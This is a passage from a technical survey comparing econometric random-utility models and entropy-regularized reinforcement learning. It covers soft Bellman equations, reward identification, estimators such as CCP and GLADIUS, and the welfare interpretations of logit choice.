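Their algorithm depends on the Gumbel assumption less than its motivation does. It is mainly useful for offline learning, where an agent has to learn from a fixed record and cannot try anything new. To estimate V(s), it picks the number h that minimizes the average over recorded actions of

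exp( (Q(s,a) − h)/σ ) − (Q(s,a) − h)/σ − 1.

Setting the derivative to zero gives h = σ log of the average of exp(Q(s,a)/σ). This is the reference-policy formula for V, with π₀ equal to the policy that produced the record. The result holds for any distribution of Q-values, Gumbel or not, and requires no estimates for actions missing from the record. Up to a constant, the loss is the negative log-likelihood for a mirrored Gumbel distribution, so the variable with that distribution is still not the Rust model's shock. On a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, the method beat earlier methods by more than 10 points.

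The exponential in the loss makes training unstable, because a few large values of Q(s,a) − h can dominate the gradient. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Q-Learning*, also found that performance could drop sharply unless they tuned σ separately for each dataset. They estimate σ for each state instead. If Q(s,a) − V(s) follows a mirrored Gumbel distribution with location 0 and scale σ(s), then V(s) is the 63.2 percent quantile of the recorded Q-values, since 1 − exp(−1) = 0.632. The 83.2 percent quantile is V(s) + 0.5772σ(s), so σ(s) is the gap between the two quantiles divided by Euler's constant, 0.5772.

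With this change and a single group of settings, Gao and colleagues matched or beat the leading offline methods across two sets of benchmarks. But their approach relies on a distributional assumption that Garg and colleagues did not need. Suppose a record contains an action worth 1 ten percent of the time and an action worth 0 otherwise. Both quantiles are then 0, so the estimate of σ(s) is also 0, while the exponential loss with σ = 1 would give the correct soft value of 0.159. Such an extreme failure is less likely with continuous actions, which Gao and colleagues study, but the quantiles still equal the soft values only if the Q-values have the assumed distribution.

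## Recovering rewards from choice probabilities

To infer preferences, a researcher has to invert the soft Bellman equation, recovering rewards from choice probabilities. With Gumbel shocks or an entropy bonus, this requires only taking logarithms and solving a system of linear equations. However, the researcher must already know the reward of one action in every state, or make an equivalent assumption, no matter how much data on the same choices is available.

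### From probabilities to rewards

The logit formula gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Subtracting this equation for action b from the one for action a removes V(s):

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = σ log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ).

The choice probabilities in a state therefore determine the differences in Q/σ between its actions. This is the logit case of a 1993 result by Hotz and Miller, who showed that choice probabilities determine the differences in Q for other shock distributions too. Rawat and Rust print the formula without σ, which is correct only if σ is 1.

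The differences do not tell us the level of Q in any state. Suppose, then, that we know β, σ, the transition probabilities, and the reward of one action k in each state, called the anchor action. For this action, V(s) = Q(s,k) − σ log π(k|s), and writing out Q gives

V(s) = r(s,k) − σ log π(k|s) + β Σ p(s′|s,k) V(s′).

We know everything here except V, so this is a linear system with one equation for each state. It has exactly one solution because β is below 1. Since −σ log π(k|s) is the average shock on the anchor action when the agent takes it, V(s) is what the agent would get by taking that action forever and receiving this average shock each time. The other values and rewards follow directly:

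Q(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s),
r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Kang and colleagues prove that this solution is unique for all states the agent can reach, and credit the result to Magnac and Thesmar.

In the accept-or-wait problem with β = 0.5 and σ = 1, suppose we observe that people accept with probability 0.550, and we know that the reward for waiting is 0. Then V = −log 0.450 + 0.5V, so V = 1.598. The value of accepting is 1.598 + log 0.550 = 1, which is also its reward because nothing follows it.

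If the anchor action k ends the problem, nothing follows it, so V(s) = r(s,k) − σ log π(k|s) and there is no system of equations to solve. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting a story to zero. In a logit model with this anchor, the value of having reached an episode is −σ times the log of the probability of quitting there, so it is high where few readers quit.

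### Why choices alone cannot identify the reward

Even if we don't know the reward of any action, we can fit the choices perfectly by setting r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s). As with the language models' log probabilities, every state then has value 0, so Q equals the reward and its softmax is π. This works for any positive choice probabilities that depend only on the state. If the reward can be any function of s and a, a perfect fit is therefore no evidence for the model.

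Many other rewards fit just as well. Take any bounded function h of the state, equal to zero once the problem has ended, and let

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s).

Along any path, the discounted h(s′) that the agent gains in one period cancels the h(s) that it loses in the next. Only −h(s₀) remains, which is the same for every plan starting from s₀, so the agent's choices don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell called this potential-based reward shaping in 1999. The cancellation works for any distribution of shocks, so the result does not depend on log-sum-exp.

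With log-sum-exp, it is easy to show that there are no other rewards with the same choice probabilities. If r₁ and r₂ both produce π, with values V₁ and V₂, each satisfies

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Subtracting one equation from the other removes π and shows that r₂ is r₁ shaped by h = V₁ − V₂. The logarithmic reward is the special case h = V.

In the accept-or-wait problem, shaping lowers the reward for accepting by h and the reward for waiting by 0.5h, where h is the number attached to the state with an open offer. The following rewards all produce an acceptance probability of 0.550.

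| Assumption | Reward for accepting | Reward for waiting | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting pays 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.598 |
| Waiting pays 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.598 |
| The two rewards average 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.931 |
| The reward is log π | −0.598 | −0.799 | 0 |

The third row uses the average reward in each state under some fixed policy instead of an anchor action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that knowing this average is enough. An anchor action is the special case in which the policy always takes the same action in a given state.

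Kang and colleagues point out that any anchor will do if we only want a reward that reproduces the behaviour. Rawat and Rust warn, however, that a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards even though the fit is perfect. For example, if we assume that the reward for waiting is 0 when it is really −0.1, we overstate the value of the offer by 0.1/(1 − β), because the agent receives the −0.1 in every period it waits. The overstatement is 0.2 for β = 0.5 and 10 for β = 0.99. A wrong anchor also affects predictions if the transition probabilities change, because the shaping term cancels only under the old ones.

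Observing the same person in a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose an offer there lapses half the time if the agent waits. Shaping then lowers the reward for waiting by 0.75h instead of 0.5h, so only the true reward, with h = 0, fits the choices in both environments. Rawat and Rust cite a general result by Cao and colleagues, who proved that two environments with sufficiently different transitions identify the reward up to a constant.

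### Scale, patience and beliefs

An anchor does not determine σ either, because choices depend on the reward only through r/σ. To express rewards in money, we need a second known reward. If we knew, for example, that replacing an engine cost the bus company $9,750 in full, the replication's estimate of 9.75σ would imply that σ is $1,000. To compare estimated rewards between two groups of people, we must also assume that their shocks have the same spread.

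The discount factor is usually an assumption as well, and it matters more because it changes the relative sizes of rewards. Suppose seven of ten people accept and waiting pays 0. With σ = 1, the offer is worth

−log 0.3/(1 − β) + log 0.7,

which gives the earlier estimates of 0.847 for β = 0 and 2.051 for β = 0.5, but 11.683 for β = 0.9. All three fit the record equally well. Rawat and Rust cite Abbring and Daljord's proof that certain restrictions on rewards can identify β.

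Researchers usually estimate the transition probabilities from recorded transitions, which assumes the agent's beliefs match the true frequencies. Anderson and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust also describe, instead took the reward as known and inferred the beliefs. They assumed that a serving tennis player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and estimated how the player thinks serve direction affects the chance of winning.

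The recovered rewards also depend on the assumed distribution of the shocks. In general, the inversion must recover both the differences in Q and the gap between V(s) and Q(s,a) from the choice probabilities. With Gumbel shocks, both have simple logarithmic formulas, while most other distributions require numerical computation and give different answers. For example, an acceptance probability of 0.550 implies an offer worth 1 under Gumbel shocks, but 1.072 under independent normal shocks with the same variance.

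### Estimating the reward without solving for it repeatedly

So far we have treated the choice probabilities as known, but in practice we have to estimate them. If eight people accept instead of seven, the estimated value of the offer rises from 2.051 to 2.996. Researchers with limited data therefore usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, θ·f(s,a).

Rust's nested fixed point estimator solves the soft Bellman equation for each trial value of θ, computes the likelihood of the recorded choices, and searches for the best θ. Hotz and Miller's conditional choice probability (CCP) estimator avoids these repeated solutions. It first estimates the choice probabilities π̂ from the data, and puts them into the policy form of the equation,

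V(s) = Σ π̂(a|s) [ θ·f(s,a) − σ log π̂(a|s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

Since π̂ is fixed, V is linear in θ. The researcher computes the expected discounted features and entropies once, then runs an ordinary logit regression. Log-sum-exp makes the average shock equal to −σ log π̂ here. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed repeating the procedure, replacing π̂ with the fitted policy each time. This nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL) method gives the same estimate as Rust's method if it converges and starts close enough to the true policy.

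Inverse reinforcement learning had the same computational problem, since maximum causal entropy methods also solve the soft Bellman equation after every change in θ. In 2017, Sharma, Kitani and Groeger brought the CCP estimator from econometrics into the field. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, showed that maximum causal entropy, Rust's estimator, CCP and NPL all maximize the same kind of likelihood. In each, the policy is a softmax of soft Q-values, but the methods differ in the policy used for later periods when calculating those values. Maximum causal entropy and Rust's estimator use the optimal policy for the current θ, CCP uses π̂, and NPL starts with π̂ and then updates it.

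Sanghvi and colleagues compared maximum causal entropy, NPL and CCP in three simulated settings. The first was a grid with obstacles, described by only three features (path, obstacle and goal). With few demonstrations, maximum causal entropy did well and the other two did poorly. Maximum causal entropy uses only the demonstrations' feature totals, which can be estimated from a few paths, whereas CCP and NPL also need choice probabilities in states that the demonstrator may never have visited. The second setting was driving a car up a hill, with a separate feature for each of 10,000 states. There, all three methods did poorly with little data and about equally well from around 400 demonstrations. They also performed similarly in the third setting, a grid of coloured objects with a neural network as the reward. Given enough data, the methods differed mainly in training time, shown here in seconds.

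| Problem | Maximum causal entropy | NPL | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Coloured objects, 256 states | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Coloured objects, 4,096 states | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

CCP was thus 13 times as fast as maximum causal entropy on the small grid and 103 times as fast on the large one.

CCP is hard to use with a very large state space because most states appear too rarely in the data to estimate π̂ well. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) therefore keeps the likelihood approach but doesn't solve for the optimal policy at each θ. Its algorithm alternates between improving the policy once and changing θ slightly. Log-sum-exp makes both steps simple. The improved policy is the softmax of the current soft Q-values, and the direction for θ is the usual gap in discounted features,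 estimated from simulated paths.

They prove that after K rounds, the average squared gradient of their objective is of order 1/√K, plus an error from approximating Q. For nonlinear rewards, this guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best reward. For linear rewards, the objective is concave, so such a point is the best one. They add that the solution is unique if we know the reward of a reference action in every state. This is the anchor condition again, though uniqueness also requires that no two values of θ give the same rewards.

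Their guarantee about sample size is less convincing. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.95, it requires about 295,000 demonstrations to get within 0.1 of the best expected log-likelihood with 95 percent confidence. The proof also takes a bound that holds only for a reward chosen before seeing the data and applies it to the estimated reward, so a correct version would require even more demonstrations. In practice, far fewer may be enough. Zeng and colleagues report that their method outperformed many existing ones in simulations, including when they used the estimated rewards to train agents in new environments.

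### Estimating the reward without a transition model

Zeng, Hong and Garcia's main method assumes that the researcher knows the transition probabilities or can sample from them. GLADIUS, the method of Kang and colleagues, requires neither. It fits a neural network for Q by maximizing the likelihood of the choices while penalizing violations of the Bellman equation for the anchor action. This penalty is hard to estimate because the data usually contain only one next state for each visit to a state. Suppose an action has reward 0 and leads to a state whose value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and β = 0.5. The correct Q is 0.5, but the target computed from each recorded transition is either 0 or 1, so the average squared error is 0.25 even at the correct Q. Minimizing this error would favour values of Q that make the next state's value less variable, whether or not they are correct.

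GLADIUS therefore trains a second network to predict V(s′) from s and a. In the example, the best prediction is 1, with an average squared error of 1. Multiplying that error by β² gives 0.25, and subtracting the result from the first error leaves zero, as it should. The reward is then Q minus β times the prediction. The method depends on log-sum-exp to compute V(s′) directly from the Q-values in s′. With most other shock distributions, each recorded transition would require a numerical approximation of the expected maximum.

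Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of the bus problem with 20 mileage levels, a replacement cost of 5, a maintenance cost equal to the mileage level, and β = 0.95. They gave Rust's estimator the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward, but gave GLADIUS neither. The table shows the mean absolute error of the estimated rewards, in percent.

| Buses, each observed for 100 periods | Rust's estimator | GLADIUS | Behavioural cloning |
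|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 46.45 |

Behavioural cloning fits only the choice probabilities. It has no anchor to determine the level of Q in each state, so the rewards recovered from it were still badly wrong with data from 5,000 buses.

GLADIUS surprisingly beat an estimator with the correct model, partly because the error measure gives most weight to common states. In one run with 1,000 buses, 71 percent of the test decisions to keep an engine came at the lowest mileage, where GLADIUS was almost exact and Rust's estimator was off by 1.2 percent. At a mileage level of 10, which never occurred among those decisions, GLADIUS was off by 6.4 percent and Rust's estimator by 1.2 percent. GLADIUS also needs the anchor action's reward as an input, while Rust's estimator had to estimate both costs.

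The method is most useful in large state spaces. Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the state without labeling them as irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, the error was 1.24 percent with two such variables, 6.07 percent with 20 and 11.35 percent with 100. With 100 added variables, there are too many states to list them or estimate a transition probability for each.

### Confidence intervals from the logarithmic reward

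We can use the reward σ log π to calculate the difference in value between two policies without choosing an anchor, even though the true reward is unidentified. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference. In the accept-or-wait problem with σ = 1, always accepting is worth −0.598 under this reward, and the observed policy is worth −0.888, the negative of its discounted entropy. The difference is 0.290, the same as under the true reward, where the values are 1 and 0.710. The calculation requires the same β and transition probabilities that the agent faced when making the recorded choices.

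In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus use this result to construct confidence intervals. Flexible machine-learning estimates of π often converge too slowly for the usual intervals to be valid, so they add a correction. Suppose a policy always takes an action that people choose half the time, but our estimate of that probability is 0.45. Ignoring the future, we would value the policy at log 0.45 = −0.799 instead of log 0.5 = −0.693. The correction is the average over the data of ν(a)/π̂(a) − 1, where ν is the policy we are evaluating and π̂ is our estimate of π. Here it is 0.5/0.45 − 1 = 0.111, which changes the error from −0.105 to 0.006. A second correction deals with errors in the estimated future values. The first correction is this simple because log-sum-exp lets us write an unobserved reward as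 the logarithm of a probability we can estimate.

The simulations tested the method on 300 datasets for each design and sample size. With 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent who adapts to a new set of actions. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value 97.0 and 94.3 percent of the time, respectively. With 2,500 trajectories, coverage was 93.7 and 90.0 percent, so the intervals were somewhat too narrow.

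They then reanalysed two economic studies without assuming a particular form for the reward. The first was Gilleskie's 1998 study of how employed people decide each day of an illness whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Using 731 illness episodes from a 1987 survey, they simulated a ban on doctor visits in the first three days. With β = 0.95, the ban reduced the expected discounted number of visits by 0.225 (interval 0.197 to 0.253). The second was Hotz and Miller's own 1993 application to contraception. Among 2,104 couples, removing sterilization as an option changed expected discounted births by −0.004 (interval −0.019 to 0.011), partly because most couples who would have chosen it switched to temporary contraception.

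In both cases, removing an option raised the estimated value of the policy, by 0.379 in the illness study and 0.385 in the contraception study. This is possible because these values include rewards but not the shocks or the entropy bonus. In the illness study, the increase hardly depended on the assumed discount factor β. It was 0.383 for β = 0.90 and 0.409 for β = 0.99. The individual rewards were much more sensitive to β. With working and not seeing a doctor as the anchor, the estimated reward for staying home without seeing a doctor on the first day rose from 0.176 to 0.859 over the same range.

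## Where the shock and entropy interpretations differ

In the illness study, removing early doctor visits raised the estimated value of patients' behaviour, excluding shocks and any entropy bonus. Whether patients would have been better off depends on what the randomness in their choices represents, and we cannot learn this from records of states and choices.

Kang sets out to prove that the econometric and entropy-regularized models "are the same model". The equivalence theorem justifies this for Q, the policy, and the distribution of recorded states and actions, and Kang concludes only that the two cannot be told apart from such records. Rawat and Rust call maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning "nearly isomorphic" to the Rust model. "Nearly" understates the match between the equations, which is exact once the shocks have mean zero and σ equals the entropy weight. The word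 makes more sense if a model includes an explanation of why choices look random. Economists explain this by shocks that only the agent sees, while Rawat and Rust's machine-learning agent has no such shocks and prefers to randomize.

Rawat notes that econometricians and reinforcement learning researchers also mean different things by "model". Econometricians mean a set of restrictions on the data and on primitives such as preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers mean a simulator. The shock and entropy interpretations give the same simulator but describe preferences differently.

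The entropy may also measure only the observer's uncertainty about the agent's actions, as in Ziebart's interpretation, in which case we learn nothing from it about how the agent decides.

### Measuring welfare

If the shocks are utility that people receive, the integrated value V measures their welfare, since it includes the gain from choosing an action when its shock is favourable. V is also the right measure for an agent who values entropy itself. If the entropy is only a modelling device, or if the random choices are mistakes, the natural measure of welfare is the expected discounted reward.

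A policy can help by one of these measures and harm by another. Suppose a new rule forces everyone to accept immediately in the accept-or-wait problem with an offer worth 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| What the randomness represents | Welfare with a free choice | Welfare under the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks to utility | 1.598 | 1 | −0.598 |
| A taste for entropy | 1.598 | 1 | −0.598 |
| Mistakes, or only the observer's uncertainty | 0.710 | 1 | +0.290 |

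A subsidy is also worth different amounts under the two interpretations. A small increase in the value of the offer raises V by 0.710 times that increase and the expected reward by 0.843 times. The effect on expected reward is larger because the subsidy also leads more people to accept, which is a further benefit if waiting was a mistake.

A larger σ raises V and lowers the expected reward. As σ increases from 0.5 to 2, V rises from 1.183 to 2.521 and the expected reward falls from 0.819 to 0.637. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proves that in a finite discounted problem, an entropy-regularized agent's expected reward never rises as the entropy weight increases.

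Under the shock interpretation, people never make mistakes, so an unlikely choice can imply a large gain. If people take an action 1 percent of the time, its shock averages 4.6σ when they take it. If some of those choices were errors, part of this gain isn't real. Rawat and Rust themselves point out that people can't be perfect optimizers if a computer program can beat all of them at chess.

Using the expected reward also requires an assumption, because a reward weight that helps to predict behaviour does not necessarily measure what people care about. Ziebart and colleagues say that the utilities in their model should be interpreted as "potentials" for inferring a distribution over decisions.

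### When the environment changes

If a policy changes only the reward or the transition probabilities, both interpretations predict the same new behaviour, provided that σ and the entropy weight stay fixed and equal. Successful predictions of this kind therefore support the shared equations but don't favour either explanation of where the randomness comes from. For example, Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin and by Lee and colleagues in which a model estimated on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted the treatment group's behaviour.

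The predictions differ if a policy changes σ but not the entropy weight. Suppose Zurcher's company switched to engines of more uniform quality, so that their hidden condition varied less. The shocks would be smaller, but there is no reason for Zurcher's taste for randomizing to change.

In the accept-or-wait problem, if a policy halves the spread of the shocks, the acceptance probability rises from 0.550 to 0.694 and V falls from 1.598 to 1.183. An economist who had fitted a model with a taste for entropy to the same choices would predict no change in either number. Conversely, an engineer can halve a trained agent's entropy weight without changing anything in its environment.

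### A second way to wait

Both interpretations also have to explain what happens when we list the same action twice. Suppose the agent can wait by pressing either a red button or a blue button, with identical consequences. If we treat these as separate actions, the soft Bellman equation becomes

V = log( e + 2 exp(V/2) ).

With y = exp(V/2), the equation becomes y² = e + 2y, so y = 1 + √(1 + e) = 2.928. V rises from 1.598 to 2.149, the acceptance probability falls from 0.550 to 0.317, and the expected reward falls from 0.710 to 0.481.

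An economist can defend this result if the two ways of waiting differ in ways the observer can't see. Waiting at home might be more pleasant on some days and waiting in a café on others, so an agent who can choose each day gains from having both. Two buttons that do the same thing should have the same shock, so adding the second button changes nothing. Nested logit covers the cases in between, with the parameter ζ measuring how independent the two shocks are.

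| Shocks to the two ways of waiting | V | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ζ = 1) | 2.149 | 0.317 |
| Correlated (ζ = 0.5) | 1.833 | 0.435 |
| Identical (ζ near 0) | 1.598 | 0.550 |

The result is harder to defend as a preference for entropy. Every time the agent waits, it receives an extra log 2, or 0.693, for choosing between two buttons with equal probability. An agent could conceivably want this, but only if it cared about the names of its actions rather than their consequences. The obvious fix is to leave out the entropy of the choice between the buttons, which amounts to making their shocks identical.

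A reference policy can also fix the problem, but only if the two buttons for waiting share the reference probability that a single button would have. With reference probabilities of ½ for accepting and ½ for waiting, the agent accepts with probability 0.653. This acceptance probability stays the same if we split the ½ for waiting equally between the two buttons, but drops to 0.503 if we give each of the three actions a reference probability of 1/3.

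For a forecaster, listing an action twice changes the inferred reward. In the earlier example, demonstrators accepted half the time, which implied that the offer was worth log 2, or 0.693. If we record which of two buttons they press when they wait, and they press each equally often, maximum causal entropy still predicts that they accept half the time. But the inferred value of the offer triples to log 8, or 2.079, because waiting is now listed as two actions.

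Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase each other. The softmax rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 percent. Pitis recommends grouping similar responses, as in nested logit.

### Why would anyone value entropy?

Rawat and Rust object that people have no evident reason to care about the entropy of their policy. In the random-utility framework, people care about a policy only for the rewards it brings. But the shock interpretation has a similar gap. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, remark that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the shocks should have an extreme-value distribution.

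Matějka and McKay's own explanation is that information is costly. Their agent does not know what each action will pay, but has prior beliefs and can investigate before choosing. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in entropy, roughly in proportion to the number of yes-or-no questions the agent would have to ask. The agent may ask about anything, and the optimal strategy gives

π(a|v) = π₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ π₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ),

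where v lists the true payoffs and π₀(a) is the overall probability of choosing a, averaged over the prior. This is the reference-policy formula, except that the agent's beliefs and the cost λ determine the reference policy. If the actions look exactly alike before the agent investigates, the π₀(a) are equal and we get the ordinary logit formula.

Suppose one of two actions pays 1 and the other 0, the agent initially thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, and λ = 1. The agent picks the better action with probability 0.731, as in our earlier logit example. Its expected payoff is 0.731 and its information cost is log 2 − 0.582 = 0.111, so its net payoff is 0.620. If the same choices came from utility shocks, welfare would be 1.313. Entropy enters the calculation because a less predictable choice requires less investigation, not because the agent enjoys randomness. The agent accepts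 some mistakes because the information needed to avoid them would cost more than the payoff it would gain.

The two interpretations also differ in what the agent knows. In the Rust model, the agent knows the utility shocks and the observer doesn't, whereas in Matějka and McKay's formula, the observer who calculates π(a|v) knows the true payoffs and the agent doesn't.

If this agent knows in advance that two buttons always have the same payoff, adding the second one does not change the probability of any other action. Adding a new option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which is impossible under any fixed distribution of utility shocks. Matějka and McKay prove this with an example. To add numbers to it, let λ = 0.5 and suppose state 1 has probability 0.75.

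| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | −5 |

When only A and B are available, the agent doesn't think it worthwhile to find out the state and always takes B. Once C is available, a mistake would lose so much utility that the agent investigates. The agent takes C in state 1 and A in state 2, with almost no errors, so the overall probability of A rises from 0 to about a quarter.

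Under rational inattention, an option can have probability zero however good it turns out to be, whereas Gumbel shocks give every option a positive probability. Goethe University Frankfurt's *New article in Quantitative Marketing and Economics* describes how Turlo and colleagues use rational inattention to model this kind of consumer behaviour, such as buyers considering only some of the products on offer.

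Using information costs as a general defence of the soft Bellman equation faces two obstacles. First, the model covers a single choice, and Rawat and Rust point out that a sequential version would have to include the agent's changing beliefs in the state. Someone who investigates an offer today will remember what they learned if it is still open tomorrow. An observer who sees only that the offer is open would be missing a persistent part of the state, which violates conditional independence. Second, the ordinary logit formula requires actions that look alike before the agent investigates, and accepting and waiting usually do not.

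How the agent responds to higher stakes depends on how we model the limit on attention. With a fixed entropy weight λ, doubling the payoffs to 2 and 0 raises the probability of the better action from 0.731 to 0.881, as it would with a fixed σ. If the agent has a fixed capacity for information, the implied λ doubles along with the payoffs, and the probability stays at 0.731. This is another way a policy can change the entropy weight without changing any utility shocks.

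Some evidence suggests that the scale of the randomness varies with the stakes. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (2020) fitted models to choices between rewards at different delays. Using a parameter that lets the softmax scale depend on reward size, it found that choices became less random as the rewards grew. A rational-inattention model fitted best among the models compared. These results count against a constant σ as much as against a constant entropy weight.

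### Guarding against the worst case

Ziebart and colleagues answer the objection differently. Nobody in the model has to value entropy, because their policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss against behaviour that matches the observed feature totals.

In the accept-or-wait problem, a forecaster could match the demonstrated total by predicting acceptance with probability 2/3 in the first period and probability 0 afterwards. But the loss would be infinite if someone accepted in the second period. Predicting ½ every period avoids that risk.

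This is a good reason to use the policy for prediction when we know the feature totals and little else. It is not a reason to count entropy as a benefit to the agent, because V now includes the forecaster's uncertainty. The forecaster also has to choose the action labels. They should combine the two buttons if they only need to know whether people accept, and keep them separate if they need to predict which button people press.

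### Deriving the bonus from axioms

Pitis addresses the objection more directly by deriving the entropy bonus from assumptions about how an agent should choose. Pitis starts from a conflict with ordinary expected utility theory, in which a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes. If an agent has a 0.731 probability of picking an action worth 1 and otherwise picks one worth 0, its expected utility is 0.731, but log-sum-exp gives 1.313. Pitis responds by distinguishing chance, which the environment imposes, from choice, which the agent controls.

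The first premise is that the agent follows expected utility theory when comparing lotteries over fixed plans, in which all randomness comes from the environment. The second is dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent ranks plans with the same first action by the expected value of what follows. Together they give the ordinary Bellman relation for fixed plans. They do not imply that the agent also averages over next states when it will face a free choice there, so Pitis has to assume this separately. The assumption is reasonable, and the Rust model makes it too.

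The remaining premises concern choice. One of them, policy independence, requires the odds between two actions to depend only on the difference between their Q-values. Write the odds as ψ(d), where d is that difference. With three actions, the odds of the first against the third are the product of the odds for the two intermediate comparisons, so

ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

If ψ is also increasing, it must be exponential, which gives the logit formula. This is essentially Luce's argument, and it fails for duplicate actions in the same way.

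The condition that ψ is increasing comes from policy monotonicity, which requires a better action to have a strictly higher probability than a worse one. With three actions of different value, this already forces the agent to randomize, because the second-best action must be more likely than the worst, so its probability can't be zero. This rules out Rawat and Rust's agent, who always takes the best action.

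The corresponding premise for V, value monotonicity, is that improving an option can't lower the value of the choice. This is easier to accept, although the softmax average violates it, as we saw earlier.

The entropy bonus itself comes from a new premise that Pitis calls Value IIA. It says that the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Pitis also assumes that a menu with a single action is worth exactly its Q-value, which corresponds to giving the shocks mean zero. Now build up a menu one action at a time. The final value must be the same whatever order we use, and Pitis shows that this is possible only if removing action a costs

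−σ log(1 − π(a)).

For two actions worth 1 and 0 with σ = 1, removing the second lowers the value from 1.313 to 1, a loss of −log 0.731 = 0.313. Adding up these losses gives log-sum-exp, and substituting that into the Bellman relation gives the soft Bellman equation. The proof needs at least three actions, so it would not show that these formulas are the only possible ones for a rule that applied only to accepting and waiting.

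The argument relies mostly on Value IIA, which Pitis acknowledges is a strong assumption. In the two-button example, the agent presses each button with probability 0.341 and accepts with probability 0.317. Value IIA implies that the agent would rather lose the offer for the current period than lose one of two identical ways to turn it down, because removing the chance to accept would lower its value by 0.381, while removing one button would lower it by 0.418.

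Pitis interprets the bonus as an option premium, the value of being able to choose rather than having an outcome imposed. As Pitis says, the axioms don't explain why choosing is valuable. They also don't determine σ. In the Rust model, choosing is valuable because the agent learns its shocks before acting and can use that information.

Pitis suggests that errors in an agent's Q estimates might supply a similar explanation, since Gumbel errors lead to softmax choices. Such errors would explain the policy but not the bonus, because log-sum-exp then overstates what the agent gets, as we saw with Extreme Q-learning.

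The derivation is more useful to an engineer than to an economist. Pitis intends the axioms as rules for designing agents, and an engineer who wants to add or remove actions without changing the odds between the others has good reason to adopt policy independence. But the derivation does not answer Rawat and Rust's question of whether people value entropy.

### Evidence that could separate the interpretations

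Some tests that seem relevant can't distinguish the two interpretations. Pitis suggests checking whether the odds between two actions change when other actions become available. This is a good test of the logit formula, but independent Gumbel shocks and an entropy bonus both imply that the odds stay the same. Watching the same agent under different transition probabilities can help identify its reward, but doesn't show why its choices look random.

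A direct way to distinguish the two interpretations is to record more of what the agent knows. If Zurcher had kept notes on oil leaks and engine noise, we could check whether they predicted his decisions at a given mileage. Under the shock interpretation, such notes should make his choices more predictable, and a complete record would predict them perfectly. If he randomized on purpose, the notes would not improve the predictions. But if the notes didn't help, that would be only weak evidence that he randomized, because he might have known something he did not write down.

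An experimenter could also offer the agent the same choice again before its circumstances change. With utilities 1 and 0 and σ = 1, an agent responding to shocks would repeat its choice every time, since the shocks would be the same. An agent that randomized independently each time would repeat it only 61 percent of the time. With real people, the experimenter would have to stop them from remembering and copying their first answer.

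Another possible test is to ask the agent for instructions before the shocks arrive. In the accept-or-wait problem, the Rust agent would write "accept", because accepting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.799 on average. It would give up as much as 0.598 in value to postpone the decision until it had seen its shocks. An agent that values the entropy of its policy could write "accept with probability 0.550" and lose nothing. But Pitis's agent would also give up value to keep the choice, because its premium disappears if someone else carries out the lottery. Willingness to give up value for flexibility therefore does not by itself prove that there are shocks.

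Complete measurements of payoffs after the choice would also help distinguish the interpretations. In the example with utilities 1 and 0, the shock interpretation implies that people get 1.313 on average whichever action they take. If the choices are mistakes or deliberate randomization, people who take the first action get 1 and those who take the second get 0. A firm's full records of costs and profits might come close to complete measurements, provided that the manager's shocks were costs to the firm and not private inconveniences.

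Fosgerau and colleagues show that rational inattention with a suitable information cost can reproduce the choice probabilities of any additive random-utility model, but only for one given prior over states. An experimenter can therefore test for information costs by changing the prior while keeping the payoffs in each state the same. People are told the prior and must work to find out which state has occurred. When the prior changes, an inattentive agent may investigate different things and choose differently in the same state, whereas an agent that already knows its payoffs has no reason to respond.
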